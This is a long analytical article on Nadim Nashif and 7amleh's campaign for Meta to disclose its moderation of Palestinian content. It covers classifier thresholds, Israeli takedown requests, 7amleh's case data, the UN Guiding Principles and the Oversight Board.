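# Nadim Nashif's calls for platform and state accountability under international frameworks

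## Who Nadim Nashif is and what he asks platforms to disclose

Nadim Nashif is the co-founder and executive director of 7amleh, the Arab Center for the Advancement of Social Media, a Palestinian digital rights organisation. He wants social media companies, above all Meta, to disclose how they moderate content about Palestine, submit to an independent human rights audit, and be held to United Nations and European Union standards. He was fifty when Columbia Journalism Review's *Tracking lost pro-Palestinian posts* (2023) profiled him at his office in Haifa, a mixed Palestinian and Jewish port city in northern Israel. According to the biography in Al-Shabaka's *Digital Censorship in the Palestinian Context*, he founded and directed Baladna, an association for Arab youth, set up the youth wing of the Balad political party, and co-founded the Wusol Digital Academy, which teaches digital marketing.

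7amleh (pronounced "hamleh") is Arabic for "campaign". The organisation trains people in digital security, publishes research and lobbies companies and governments; 7amleh (2026) counted 1,131 trainees in the first half of the year. It began taking cases in 2021, during Israeli air strikes on Gaza and protests over evictions in the Sheikh Jarrah neighbourhood of East Jerusalem, when staff put up a form for people whose posts had disappeared. About five hundred submissions arrived in two weeks, Columbia Journalism Review reported. In the seven weeks after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the team received more than 1,400, compared with 1,100 in all of 2022.

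These reports go into 7amleh's database of cases, the Palestinian Observatory of Digital Rights Violations (7or). Users describe what happened and can attach a screenshot. 7amleh then often appeals to the company on their behalf. It appeals to Meta as a member of the Trusted Partner Programme, a Meta channel for selected civil society groups.

### How Meta moderates a post

Software does much of the content moderation on Facebook and Instagram. According to Meta (2022), an AI model called a classifier predicts whether a post belongs to a forbidden category such as hate speech. Each prediction has a confidence score. A separate system then deletes the post, demotes it so that fewer people see it, sends it to a human reviewer, or leaves it alone. The software acts when the score is above a threshold, which Meta can raise or lower without changing its published rules.

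Posts also reach the system through reports from users and governments, and through software that compares new videos with a bank of videos Meta has already judged.

When Meta removes content, it can also add a "strike" to the user's account. On Facebook, the first strike brings a warning, the seventh a one-day ban on posting, and the tenth a thirty-day ban. The user may get a notice and can usually appeal to Meta. If that fails, the user can appeal to the Oversight Board, which Meta created and funds to rule on individual content decisions.

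In November 2023, for example, Meta's software removed an Instagram video that showed injured and lifeless children on the ground after a strike on or near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza City. According to the Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision, a classifier had flagged the video as too graphic. The user appealed, and the software rejected the appeal because the classifier's confidence was high. No person at Meta looked at the post at either stage. After the Board picked the case for review, Meta restored the video behind a warning screen.

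That removal was over-enforcement, which means acting against content that breaks no rule. Nashif also complains of under-enforcement, where a platform fails to act against content that does break its rules. In October 2023, The Intercept (2023) found dozens of Instagram results for a Hebrew hashtag meaning roughly "erase Gaza". It also cited a Wall Street Journal report that Meta had not been running its Hebrew hostile-speech classifier on Instagram comments because it had too little data for the classifier to work.

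Many of the Palestinian complaints concern Meta's Dangerous Organisations and Individuals policy (DOI policy). Meta keeps a list of groups and people that it associates with violence or serious offline harm. Those listed may not have accounts, and nobody may praise or support them. Hamas is on the list, which Meta has never published in full. Users may report on a listed group, discuss it neutrally or condemn it, but Meta removes references when it cannot tell what the user meant.

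*The Platformicide of Palestine 2021–2025* (Cristiano, 2026), a study for 7amleh, gives an example of content moderation going wrong. In April 2025 a journalist posted a statement, attributed to Hamas, that the group was considering a ceasefire proposal. Meta took the post down and later restored it.

### The five demands of 2021

Nashif set out what he wants disclosed in The New Arab's *Facebook is not doing enough against anti-Palestinian hate* (2021), an opinion article under his own name. The Oversight Board had just recommended an independent review of bias in Facebook's moderation, a step that he welcomed and thought too small. The demands themselves belong to a coalition. Earlier that year 7amleh, 16 other organisations and more than 50 artists, journalists and human rights defenders had launched a campaign called #StopSilencingPalestine, and Nashif restated its list:

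- an independent, public audit of moderation policies on Palestine
- full disclosure of the Israeli government's removal requests, "legal and voluntary", with their number, the kind of content and the rate of compliance
- disclosure of where automation moderates Palestinian content, which classifiers it uses and how often they err
- publication of the internal lists of "terrorist" and "extremist" groups
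- a commitment to design policies together with civil society

His evidence came from two weeks in May 2021, when 7amleh logged at least 250 removals or restrictions on Instagram and 179 removals on Facebook, all reported by users. When 7amleh contested removals, Facebook restored 20% of the content. The company tended to explain such cases as human mistakes or technical faults. In one case, it said moderators had confused Al-Aqsa mosque with the Al-Aqsa Martyrs' Brigade, an armed group. Nashif objected that these case-by-case explanations could not account for how often removals happened or how varied they were.

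The argument for publishing the lists is the simplest of the five, since people cannot follow a rule without knowing its contents. Disclosing everything about classifiers is harder to defend because it could help people evade them. Publishing error rates carries little of that risk, since knowing how often a classifier is wrong in Palestinian Arabic does not show anyone how to evade it.

### Why the error rates matter

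Meta normally hides a comment as hateful only when its system is 80% certain. After 7 October 2023, it lowered that threshold to 40% across a swath of the Middle East, and then to 25% for the Palestinian territories alone. US Senator Elizabeth Warren cited these figures, which the Wall Street Journal had reported, in a letter to Mark Zuckerberg that December.

According to Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, which covers the same reporting, a Meta spokesperson said that more comments from Palestinians broke the rules, so the company needed a lower threshold there to get the same results as elsewhere.

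These percentages all come from one newspaper investigation, but Meta confirmed to the Oversight Board that it had made a related change, lowering the thresholds for automatic removal under its rules on graphic content, hate speech, incitement and bullying for posts from Israel and Gaza in every language. The Board did not publish any figures. As of 11 December 2023, Meta had not restored the earlier thresholds.

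Suppose the scores are well calibrated, so that 80% of the comments scored at 80% break a rule. Then about 200 of every 1,000 comments with that score break no rule. Of every 1,000 comments scored at 25%, about 750 break no rule, and at the lower threshold the software hides all 1,000.

This does not mean that three quarters of everything Meta hid was innocent, because a threshold of 25% also catches the comments that score 90%. Take an invented batch of 3,000 comments, with 1,000 each at scores of 90%, 50% and 25%:

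| Threshold | Comments hidden | Hidden wrongly | Rule-breaking comments left up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,000 | 100 | 750 |
| 25% | 3,000 | 1,350 | 0 |

In this batch, the lower threshold ends under-enforcement but wrongly hides more than thirteen times as many comments. Whether that tradeoff was fair in October 2023 depends on how many real comments received each score, which Meta has not disclosed, and on how well the scores were calibrated. Ynetnews reported that Meta's automatic systems had trouble with both Hebrew and the Palestinian dialect. If a model classifies a dialect poorly, a comment it scores at 25% may not have a 25% chance of breaking the rules.

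Meta has since answered part of the demand. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) introduced a global figure for "enforcement precision", the share of its removals that were correct. Social Media Today quotes figures of more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, which means that up to 13 of every 100 Instagram removals were mistakes. Meta also put wrongful removals at under 0.1% of all content, which could be up to 100 million posts in every 100 billion.

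Meta now also estimates the number of such mistakes, as "false positive volume". Its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) reported a consistent rate of mistakes in the last quarter of 2025, except that the number of false positives had risen by over 100%.

This is more than Meta disclosed in 2021, but it is not what Nashif asked for. Meta samples content in several languages to produce one global figure, and nobody can use that figure to calculate the error rate for Arabic, let alone for posts about Palestine. The figure also covers only removals, so it leaves out posts that stay up but that Meta shows to fewer people.

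### Requests from the Israeli state

A government can ask a platform to remove a post because it breaks the law, or it can report the post, as any user can, for breaking the platform's own rules. The second kind of request is voluntary and doesn't have to go through a court. Israel sends its requests through the Cyber Unit of its Ministry of Justice, which according to Nashif has sent Facebook tens of thousands since 2015.

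The relationship became public in 2016. The Intercept (2016) described Facebook working directly with Israeli officials on what to remove, while those officials were threatening legislation. Ayelet Shaked, then justice minister, claimed that Facebook complied with 95% of the requests. The state attorney's office counted more than 14,000 requests to Google and Facebook in 2018 and said the companies complied with about 90% of them. It gave a compliance rate of 92% for 2023. A 2025 report by Drop Site News put the rate since 7 October 2023 at 94%.

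Nashif wrote in 2021 that the Cyber Unit was "likely" behind many of the removals that 7amleh had recorded. He could not show this, and the compliance rates do not show it either. A rate of 94% could mean that Meta approved the requests with little scrutiny, or that Israeli officials had learned to report only posts that clearly break Meta's rules. Somebody outside the company would have to see the posts to determine which explanation is right.

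The Intercept's *Israel Asked Facebook to Censor Iran War Content, Internal Documents Show* (2026) describes some of the requests, based on company records from the war with Iran. Israel asked Meta to take down posts mourning Ayatollah Khamenei, posts supporting Iran's retaliation and images of missile impacts. Some requests went beyond the war and targeted posts expressing outrage at a far-right minister's storming of Al-Aqsa Mosque. In some cases the state attorney's office claimed only that a post broke Meta's rules, not that it broke Israeli law.

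The records also include wording about the October 7 attack copied unchanged from Israel's requests during the Gaza war. Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, took this as a sign that the officials "don't expect their requests are being reviewed very carefully". Her inference about the officials is reasonable, but the copied wording is weaker evidence of how carefully Meta's reviewers check the requests.

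Meta granted some of the requests but would not say how many, and The Intercept could not establish why it granted them. One source said Meta had so far refused a broader Israeli request to ban all images of war damage in Israel. Meta spokesperson Daniel Roberts said that anyone may report content, that Meta judges every report by its own policies regardless of who sends it, and that it was "wrong and irresponsible" to suggest anything improper.

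Roberts's answer may be accurate without resolving the problem. Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps is on Meta's list of dangerous organisations, so a post cheering its missiles can break the rules, while a post cheering the Israeli or US military does not. An Israeli official who cites the DOI policy may therefore be right about what it forbids. The demands for the requests and for the list belong together because an outsider who had only one of them could not tell a correct removal from one made as a favour.

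Meta's existing notices do not fill the gap. Its *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* describes better notification for users when Meta removes content after a formal government report under local law, but not when a request cites only Meta's own rules.

### The 2026 study and its limits

In June 2026, 7amleh published the largest analysis of its own records so far. Fabio Cristiano of Utrecht University led the research, and 7amleh supplied the data, which consisted of 3,520 cases that users had submitted to 7or between January 2021 and December 2025. The cases were split almost evenly between Facebook and Instagram.

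Cristiano could identify the rule at issue in only 1,144 cases, or 32.5%. The DOI policy accounted for 654 of those, or 57.2%, which is the figure 7amleh puts forward. Those 654 were 18.6% of all cases. Among journalists' cases with a known rule, the share was higher, at 128 of 180. The most common penalty was suspension of the whole account, in about a third of cases, ahead of feature restrictions and the removal of single posts.

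7amleh appealed 2,828 of the cases to Meta and got no answer in about 48% of them. Meta reversed its decision in 926.

In a comment printed by Mondoweiss, Nashif said the study's findings "reflect deeper structural bias and racism within Meta's moderation systems". The data do not support so broad a claim, because everyone in the sample had heard of 7amleh and had already decided that Meta had wronged them. Cristiano acknowledges that the study addresses how often users report wrongful moderation, not whether Palestinian content is more likely to suffer it than other content. The same report nevertheless calls the erasure of Palestinian presence "structural and intentional", although user complaints cannot establish intent.

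Human Rights Watch (2023) reviewed its own set of 1,050 cases from more than 60 countries and described a similar pattern. It also warned that the cases were not necessarily representative. The agreement is useful mostly as evidence that these kinds of error occur, and it cannot establish how often.

The count of rules is also less certain than it looks, because in many of the 1,144 cases Meta never named the rule and the researchers inferred it from what the user had sent in. So even the headline figure overstates how many users Meta told which rule they had broken, and the DOI share depends partly on the researchers' judgement. Only 620 cases, 17.6% of the total, included a screenshot of the disputed content.

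Some totals differ from page to page. Unanswered appeals are given as 1,355 of 2,828 in one place and 1,363 of 2,800 in another, and reversals as 926 or 927. These differences are too small to matter, but there is a larger error in the figures for media outlets. The text gives 465 cases under the DOI policy, of which only 20 had sufficient grounds, but 465 is the total number of media cases in the dataset, and 102 of them fell under that policy.

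The rise in restorations needs the most careful interpretation. Cristiano reports 17 restorations before 7 October 2023 and 330 after it, and takes this as a sign that moderation became less accurate. But those numbers cover only cases in which Meta communicated with 7amleh about the appeal. Across all cases, the restoration rate rose from 24% to 30%. With 1,938 cases before that date and 1,582 after it, those rates give roughly 465 and 475 restorations, which fits the overall total. On that reading, Meta restored about as many posts and accounts in each period, but in the earlier one it mostly did so without communicating with 7amleh about the appeal.

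Other figures also support this. The share of appeals that drew no communication fell from 58.8% to 31.8%. Removals that Meta admitted were incorrect rose from 14 to 248, but a company that responds to more appeals will admit more mistakes even if it makes no more of them. Moderation may well have got worse too, since Meta had lowered its thresholds, which produces more errors unless something else offsets it. The restoration figures cannot distinguish worse moderation from more candour. About 580 of the restorations also seem to have come with no message, so an unanswered appeal did not always mean that Meta had done nothing.

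Despite these doubts, a narrower finding is solid. In hundreds of cases, Meta reversed its decision after 7amleh stepped in, and in most of them it never explained what had gone wrong.

Meta does not seem to have responded publicly to the study. Kishtwari (2026) wrote in *Meta Systematically Suppresses Palestinian Voices, Research Finds* that Novara Media had asked the company for comment, but the article includes no reply.

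### From five demands to eleven

The study ends with eleven recommendations, which 7amleh makes in its own name. Most of the 2021 list is still there.

| Coalition's demand, 2021 | 7amleh's position, June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Independent public audit | Kept, for the period since 7 October 2023, with "heightened" human rights due diligence (a company's own process for finding and addressing the harm it does) |
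| Disclosure of Israeli government requests | Widened to all outside takedown requests, including state-linked channels |
| Disclosure of automation, classifiers and error rates | No direct counterpart |
| Publication of the lists of dangerous groups | Kept, with new safeguards for journalists, researchers and human rights defenders |
| Co-design with civil society | Narrowed to a part in due diligence and in guidance for reviewers of Arabic content |

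The additions come from five years of case work. 7amleh now wants Meta to tell users when it has demoted their content, and to let them appeal. Users call this hidden demotion "shadowbanning", and it is hard to prove. Cristiano found only 58 cases, 56 of them after 7 October 2023, and the evidence was often a sudden fall in views, which can have other causes. But in one case, an activist with almost 70,000 followers and very few views per story got the account's reach back after an appeal. Meta also told 7amleh 273 times that an account was "active and unrestricted", often while its owner was still reporting restrictions, and a duty to notify would settle such disputes.

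In another new demand, 7amleh asks Meta to restore wrongly removed urgent reporting while it is still timely. It also asks Meta to suspend journalists only in cases that meet a published standard, and to reverse a July 2024 rule under which the company removes some attacks on "Zionists" when it takes the word to mean Jews or Israelis. Unlike everything on the 2021 list, this last demand asks Meta to change the content of a rule rather than disclose a rule or apply one better.

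7amleh no longer asks for error rates by name, though an audit of Meta's moderation systems might reveal them. The omission is odd because Meta is handing more moderation to software. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) announced a gradual move to more advanced AI systems, which cover the languages of 98% of people online. Meta will switch to them only where they consistently outperform its existing systems in tests, and people will still make the final decision when a user appeals the loss of an account. Meta gave early results for scams, sexual solicitation and the impersonation of public figures, but none for the DOI policy or for Arabic.

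## The UN Guiding Principles and the UN's independent experts

When 7amleh asks Meta for "heightened" human rights due diligence, it uses the language of the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (Guiding Principles), which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed unanimously in 2011. The document has three parts. States have a duty to protect people against abuse by companies. Companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, whatever governments do. Victims should have access to a remedy, through a court, another public body or the company's own complaints process.

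Governments are not responsible for everything a private company does, but they can breach international law by failing to take appropriate steps to prevent, investigate and punish abuse. According to the official commentary on the Guiding Principles, international law does not generally require them to regulate what their companies do abroad. But in areas of conflict, a company's home government should warn it of the risks and impose consequences, such as withdrawing public support, if it fails to cooperate. Meta's home government is that of the United States. Israel itself sends Meta removal requests, so Palestinians can hardly rely on the Israeli government to protect them from wrongful removals.

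Under the UN Guiding Principles, companies should avoid infringing internationally recognised human rights, such as free expression and non-discrimination, and address any harm in which they are involved. In wartime, they should also respect international humanitarian law, which protects civilians. Meta committed to the Guiding Principles in its 2021 corporate human rights policy.

### How due diligence works

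Human rights due diligence has four steps:

- assess actual and possible harm, with expert help and in consultation with the people affected
- act on the findings, with a budget and somebody responsible
- track whether the response works
- communicate how the company is addressing the harm, with formal public reports where the risks are severe

The process is ongoing, so a company should reassess its effects before it launches a product or changes a policy, and when tensions rise around it.

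What the company should do about a harm depends on how it is involved. The examples in this table are invented:

| Involvement | Example | What the company should do | Does it owe a remedy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes the harm | A platform's own rule shuts out one ethnic group | Stop | Yes |
| Contributes to it | A platform pays a user to publish incitement, and an attack follows | Stop contributing, and use its leverage to reduce the remaining harm | Yes |
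| Is directly linked to it | A user plans an attack over a messaging service without the company's knowledge | Use its leverage, and consider ending the relationship | No, though it may help |

Leverage means the ability to change what the wrongdoer does. A company's activities include its omissions, so a platform that knowingly leaves incitement online may be contributing to harm. Much of the argument about social media is over whether platforms contribute to harm or are only linked to it, and the Guiding Principles have no platform-specific test for this.

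The commentary advises companies operating in a conflict to treat the risk of complicity in gross abuses as a matter of legal compliance, to consult independent experts and to make sure they do not worsen the situation. Later UN guidance calls this "heightened" due diligence and adds an analysis of the conflict itself, covering who the parties are, what drives the violence and how the company's own products affect it. For Meta, that would mean asking whether its moderation and payments favour one side, as well as whether each decision followed the rules.

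### From the 2023 briefing to the 2024 report

7amleh made this argument in an October 2023 briefing, within weeks of the Hamas attack. It wrote that companies are obliged not to contribute to harm, that they were doing so in the current crisis, and that they therefore had to provide remedies. It had recorded 1,009 verified violations since 7 October, 411 of them censorship and 598 hate speech, incitement or harassment. Of those, 627 were on Meta's platforms. Separately, a language model had labelled more than 590,000 posts as hateful or violent, most of them on X. The model's total, like Meta's own figures, means little without an error rate.

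Telegram is the briefing's best example of a company contributing to harm. Moderators of some Telegram groups posted the addresses of Palestinians and of community gatherings and called on followers to plan attacks. Telegram knew about the danger and had the power to act, but it refused 7amleh's appeal to take the groups down. TikTok, by contrast, had restored prominent accounts and worked with civil society, though 7amleh still found Hebrew incitement there.

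7amleh also complained of a "whac-a-mole process", in which civil society groups contest one wrongful removal after another while the systems that cause them stay the same. This criticism fits the Guiding Principles, under which a company should use complaints to track whether its policies work. A company that restores a post without asking why its software removed it is not doing this.

7amleh's legal language is less accurate. The Guiding Principles create no new obligations in international law, separate a company's responsibility from its legal liability, and use the word "should" throughout. 7amleh nevertheless wrote again in September 2024 that the Principles "mandate" due diligence. It would be more accurate to say that Meta falls short of a standard it has accepted.

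In that later report, *Palestinian Digital Rights, Genocide, and Big Tech Accountability* (2024), 7amleh's advocacy department extended the argument to companies that sell computing services to the Israeli state. The report's main example is Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing and AI tools. Google had said the contract served ministries such as finance and health and was not directed at classified military work on weapons or intelligence. But Colonel Racheli Dembinski, who headed an army computing unit, told a conference in July 2024 that the army had turned to Amazon, Google and Microsoft when preparations for invading Gaza overloaded its own systems.

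7amleh treats the colonel's account as contradicting Google's. The account undermines the idea that the contract is purely civilian, but it does not establish which military tasks ran on Google's servers. The evidence about Amazon is more specific. 7amleh cites a +972 Magazine investigation, which reported that the army stored surveillance data on Amazon's servers and used it to confirm air strikes, some of which killed or injured civilians.

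7amleh is right to write cautiously of "potential complicity". According to the UN commentary, the usual criminal standard for aiding a crime is knowingly giving practical help or encouragement that has a substantial effect on it. Selling storage to an army is practical help, but it is much harder to prove what the seller knew and how much the storage contributed to a particular crime.

The report asks companies to publish independent human rights impact assessments, report on their contracts with police and armies, and guarantee that clients do not commit war crimes with technology that has a known military use. The guarantee would be the hardest to give, because a cloud provider may not be able to see what a customer runs on its servers.

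### Paying pages that promote settlements

Meta also pays some Facebook users a share of the revenue from advertisements on their posts, based on views, plays and other interactions. In April 2026, 7amleh published *Monetizing Occupation* (Qadi, 2026), a study of who receives this money. Qadi began with an archive kept by the group What To Fix, which draws on Meta's lists of paid publishers, and found dozens of Israeli far-right and settlement-related accounts. Qadi reviewed their posts by hand, saved screenshots and links, and described 16 pages in detail. Six belong to settlers and their supporters, four to people or outlets that Qadi accuses of celebrating violence, and four to right-wing media. The other two are the Arabic page of the Israel Police and the page of a fitness centre in the occupied Golan Heights.

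Qadi calls the pages a representative sample but does not explain the selection. Without a count of all paid Israeli pages, nobody can tell how common such cases are. The study also gives no earnings for individual pages, only the $2 billion that Facebook reported paying creators across the platform in 2024.

The police page is the clearest breach, because Meta's rules bar government agencies from earning, whatever they post. It has been in the scheme almost continuously since November 2021. Another page, which has been earning since late 2024, promotes the Hilltop Youth, young settlers who build outposts that are illegal even under Israeli law. Some of them attack Palestinians. In January 2026, a news page with more than half a million followers posted a "call to the Air Force", telling it that Gaza was "clean of hostages" and at its disposal.

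Qadi's claim that the pages violate Meta's own policies is much weaker for other pages. One settler advertises a bed and breakfast, another runs tours to springs in the West Bank, and the fitness centre is included because of its location. The settlements are illegal under international law, which is a good reason under the Guiding Principles for Meta not to fund businesses in them. But an advertisement for a guest room does not obviously break Meta's rules on violence or hate.

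Pinhasi Bar-On, an Israeli soldier, joined the scheme in late December 2025, but the posts from Gaza that Qadi reproduces date from February 2024 to August 2025. They are evidence that Meta vetted the account badly, since members must follow Meta's content rules, but not that Meta paid for those posts. The closest connection between money and settlement is a 2025 post on the Hilltop Youth page that carried advertising and introduced an illegal outpost the settlers were still establishing. A November 2025 post by the tour guide, Yeshurun Bartov, also carried advertising and promoted a site near the settlement of Tel Menashe.

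Palestinian creators in the West Bank and Gaza normally cannot join at all, because Palestine is not on Meta's list of eligible countries. A few get around this with an administrator or bank account abroad. Bartov and the owner of the bed and breakfast live in West Bank settlements and can earn, presumably because Meta treats them as residents of Israel. Two people can therefore live a few miles apart in the same occupied territory and have different rights to earn. This is the study's most important finding, and it does not depend on how anyone interprets a post.

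Qadi also argues that moderation interrupts the earnings of the Palestinian outlets that can earn money from Meta. The evidence is a set of timelines with gaps in payments, including one for Arab 48, a Palestinian outlet based in Israel. The timelines establish that Meta suspended the payments, but not why.

Commenting on the findings in Middle East Eye's *Meta 'financially enabling' Israeli settler violence against Palestinians, report says*, Nashif said that for a decade Meta had over-moderated Palestinian content while freely allowing violent rhetoric in Hebrew. He argued that payment now gave people a reason to produce more of that rhetoric, and called this "a vicious cycle". Meta had not replied to Middle East Eye by publication.

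### The payments and the four steps

Meta merged its payment schemes into one programme in September 2025, a change that calls for a new assessment. Qadi writes that there is no evidence of due diligence on payments in the occupied territory, and concludes that Meta failed to assess the risks. That conclusion goes too far, because Meta may have done an assessment and kept it private. But under the Guiding Principles a company has to "know and show" that it respects rights, so not disclosing an assessment would still be a failure to communicate.

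Meta's responsibilities depend on how it is involved in the harm. Settlers who burn a Palestinian home cause that harm. Nashif's "vicious cycle" amounts to a claim that Meta contributes to violence by rewarding the people who promote it. This is plausible because pay rises with engagement, and angry posts often get a lot of engagement. Testing the claim would require comparing what these pages posted before and after they joined, which Qadi does not do. Even if Meta is only linked to the violence, it should use its considerable leverage, since it can stop the payments. A company that contributed to the violence would also owe the victims a remedy.

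The exclusion of Palestinian creators is a simpler case because Meta wrote the list of eligible countries and so causes any harm that results. Meta might have a legal or banking reason for leaving Palestine out, but Qadi reports no explanation from the company.

As for tracking, What To Fix had already reported on the police page in October 2025, and Qadi found that it was still earning money afterwards. A routine check for government agencies should have caught the page years earlier.

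Qadi asks for regular independent audits of paid accounts, especially in conflict areas, with the aggregate results published. Qadi also asks Meta to publish figures by country for eligibility, removals and reinstatements, and to give creators a clear way to appeal. The audits and country figures would help show whether the 16 pages are typical.

### What the UN's experts can do

The Human Rights Council appoints independent experts to monitor particular subjects and countries. Some are special rapporteurs, who work alone and without pay. Others sit in groups, such as the five-member Working Group on Business and Human Rights. They can publish reports, make recommendations, and write to governments and companies about individual cases, wider patterns or laws. They cannot compel a company to answer, hand over documents or pay compensation.

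The UN experts' letters about Gaza show how much depends on the recipient's goodwill. On 18 April 2024, the Working Group and several special rapporteurs wrote to Meta, X, Google and Telegram. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UN experts urge X (formerly Twitter), Meta, Telegram & Google to address human rights concerns* (2024), the experts raised allegations of hate speech, incitement, disinformation and "systematic censorship" of Palestinian voices. They asked what due diligence each company had done under the Guiding Principles. They also wrote to the United States and the United Arab Emirates, where the companies are based.

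The letters became public on 16 June. By 20 June, only Google had replied publicly. Meta did so on 29 August, more than four months after the experts wrote, and the Resource Centre lists no public reply from X or Telegram. Some of the Working Group's earlier requests had also gone unanswered. Google, Telegram and X did not answer the Resource Centre's own questions about heightened due diligence, and the Centre found Meta's answer "overly general".

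The allegations resemble those 7amleh had been making since October 2023, but this does not show that 7amleh prompted the letters. The experts referred only to information they had received, and the Resource Centre does not name its source.

That August, Irene Khan, then the special rapporteur on freedom of expression, reached a broader conclusion in *Global threats to freedom of expression arising from the conflict in Gaza* (Khan, 2024). She found "an extensive pattern of unlawful, discriminatory and disproportionate restrictions" on advocacy for Palestinian rights. The finding covers states, social media companies and other private bodies together, not just Meta. Khan also called social media the main channel for information to and from Gaza and a major carrier of disinformation and hate speech.

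The legal tests in Khan's report are its most useful part. A state may restrict speech only under a law that is precise and public, and only as far as necessary for a legitimate aim such as protecting other people's rights. If Meta applied the same test to its own rules, an unpublished list of dangerous organisations would have trouble meeting it. For incitement, Khan points to the Rabat Plan of Action, UN guidance under which the decision depends on the context, the speaker's status and intent, the content, the audience and reach, and how imminent the harm is. Qadi's cases would differ quite sharply on those factors. A call to the air force, sent to half a million followers while Israeli strikes on Gaza continued despite a ceasefire, is far more serious than an offer of a weekend in a settlement.

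Francesca Albanese, the special rapporteur on the occupied Palestinian territory, went further than either Khan or the Working Group. In her 2025 report, *From economy of occupation to economy of genocide*, she named dozens of companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent Alphabet, and argued that businesses should withdraw from dealings that sustain the occupation. In July 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on her, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused her of trying to prompt International Criminal Court action against American and Israeli officials, companies and executives. The State Department also objected to her letters to American firms, which it called threatening. Writing to companies is an ordinary part of a rapporteur's work, so the sanctions penalized the use of one of the few tools these experts have.

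7amleh has continued to take its case to the UN in Geneva. During the Human Rights Council session of February 2026, it held a side event called "Digital Democracy Under Attack" with the network Innovation for Change. It presented evidence on surveillance, legal harassment and online restrictions to diplomats and UN officials. 7amleh's account of the event mentions no later decision by the Council or its experts.

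### A standard nobody enforces

Meta can ignore the Guiding Principles, which is the obvious objection to relying on them. Qadi tries to strengthen the legal case by writing that the International Court of Justice's advisory opinion of July 2024 placed a duty on "non-state actors" not to assist Israel's unlawful presence in the occupied territory. The opinion addressed states and international organisations, not companies, so it gives governments a reason to regulate Meta but does not bind Meta directly.

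Nashif has reached a similar view of the Principles' weakness. On 2 December 2025 he opened 7amleh's conference in Brussels with an analysis of the "declining efficacy" of business and human rights frameworks in holding large technology companies to account, and invited the audience to find new solutions. 7amleh's press release (2025) summarizes his conclusion in one sentence and doesn't give his reasons. The unanswered letters would support his view that the frameworks are weak, but it is less clear that they have declined, because they never had an enforcement mechanism.

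Others at 7amleh have drawn the same lesson. In *Why we must demand accountability from Meta over Palestine*, Abukhater (2026), 7amleh's policy manager, still measured Meta's conduct against the Guiding Principles, but wrote that accountability "cannot stop at voluntary action" and called on regulators to hold platforms to enforceable standards.

In May 2026, 7amleh met with several partners in Brussels for its first "strategic litigation convening", to discuss how lawsuits could hold technology companies accountable. 7amleh has not announced a case. The Guiding Principles could be useful in court because a claimant can cite them as the standard of care that a company accepted. The UN commentary notes that civil claims can rest on a company's alleged contribution to harm, and that due diligence does not automatically protect the company from liability. But a court would want to know how much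 Meta paid a given page, for which posts, and what those posts led people to do.

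## The Meta Oversight Board and the demand for a human rights audit

Unlike the UN's experts, the Oversight Board can make Meta act, but only on the post it is reviewing. People can appeal to the Board if Meta removed their post or left up a post they reported. The Board cannot hear every case and, according to its *Announcement of Case* (2021), gives priority to those that could affect many users, matter greatly to public debate or raise important questions about Meta's rules.

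Meta must carry out the Board's ruling on a post. The Board can also make policy recommendations, which Meta must answer but may reject. Meta can ask the Board for advice on a rule without waiting for an appeal. It then has 60 days to respond publicly to that advice, as the Oversight Board (2023) explained when it accepted one such request.

Meta funds the Board, but the Board has still ruled against the company. In its first review, in February 2021, it overturned five of six decisions, according to The Forward's *Is Facebook biased against Palestinians?* A more practical limit is that Meta can decline to hand over the records it holds.

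### From one repost to an independent review

The case began on 10 May 2021, when an Egyptian with more than 15,000 followers reposted an item from Al Jazeera's Arabic Facebook page. It showed two masked men from the Al-Qassam Brigades, the armed wing of Hamas, and quoted the Brigades' spokesman, who gave Israeli soldiers until 6pm to leave Al-Aqsa Mosque and Sheikh Jarrah. The user added one word, "Ooh".

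The Oversight Board's *Shared Al Jazeera post* decision describes what happened next in unusual detail. Another Egyptian user reported the post as terrorism, and an Arabic-speaking moderator in North Africa removed it under the DOI policy. When the user appealed, a routing error sent the case to a reviewer in Southeast Asia who spoke no Arabic and, working from a machine translation, also found a violation. Facebook barred the user from posting for three days and from livestreaming or advertising for thirty, while Al Jazeera's original post stayed up throughout.

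The user then appealed to the Board. After the Board selected the case, Facebook decided that the removal was a mistake and restored the post. It could not explain why two moderators had judged otherwise, because moderators do not have to record their reasons.

In September 2021 the Board agreed that Facebook was right to restore the post. The Board had also asked Facebook how many requests Israel had made to remove content about that spring's fighting. Facebook replied that it had received no "valid legal request" about this post, and declined to say more. Its answer did not rule out that an Israeli official had reported the post without making a legal request.

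The Board recommended that Facebook clarify its exceptions for news and neutral discussion, translate rule changes faster, and publish figures on government requests. It also recommended that a body tied to neither side of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict examine whether Facebook's moderation of Arabic and Hebrew content, including its use of automation, was unbiased, and that the results be public. The examination was to cover incitement against any target as well as the treatment of Palestinian posts.

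In his October 2021 article for The New Arab, Nashif called this "a step in the right direction" but not enough. He wrote that the Egyptian case was only "the tip of the iceberg" and that much of the content Facebook had removed that May broke no rules and documented abuses against Palestinians. He also complained that Facebook had failed to stop Israeli mobs from using WhatsApp, which it owns, to organise attacks that killed at least two Palestinian citizens of Israel. He asked how Facebook would protect its users from government interference.

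That last complaint is a little unfair to the Board, which had recommended that Facebook publish the requests it receives from governments. But the Board could not require this, and Meta still had not done it more than four years later.

The Board's recommendations left out the lists of dangerous groups. 7amleh's *The Oversight Board's decision on Palestine* (2021), a statement signed with eight other organisations, repeated the coalition's demand for the lists. It said that, at a minimum, Facebook should publish how many of the listed groups and people came from each country or region, and how many appeared on no government's list. Those figures could reveal a lopsided list without naming anyone on it.

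### What the BSR review found

Meta hired Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a consultancy and network with more than 300 member companies. BSR conducted its review from September 2021 to April 2022 and published its findings in September 2022. It interviewed Meta staff and people affected in Israel, Palestine and elsewhere, studied individual cases, and examined internal data on decisions by reviewers and software. The review covered only May 2021, and Meta had chosen a "rapid" exercise over a full human rights impact assessment.

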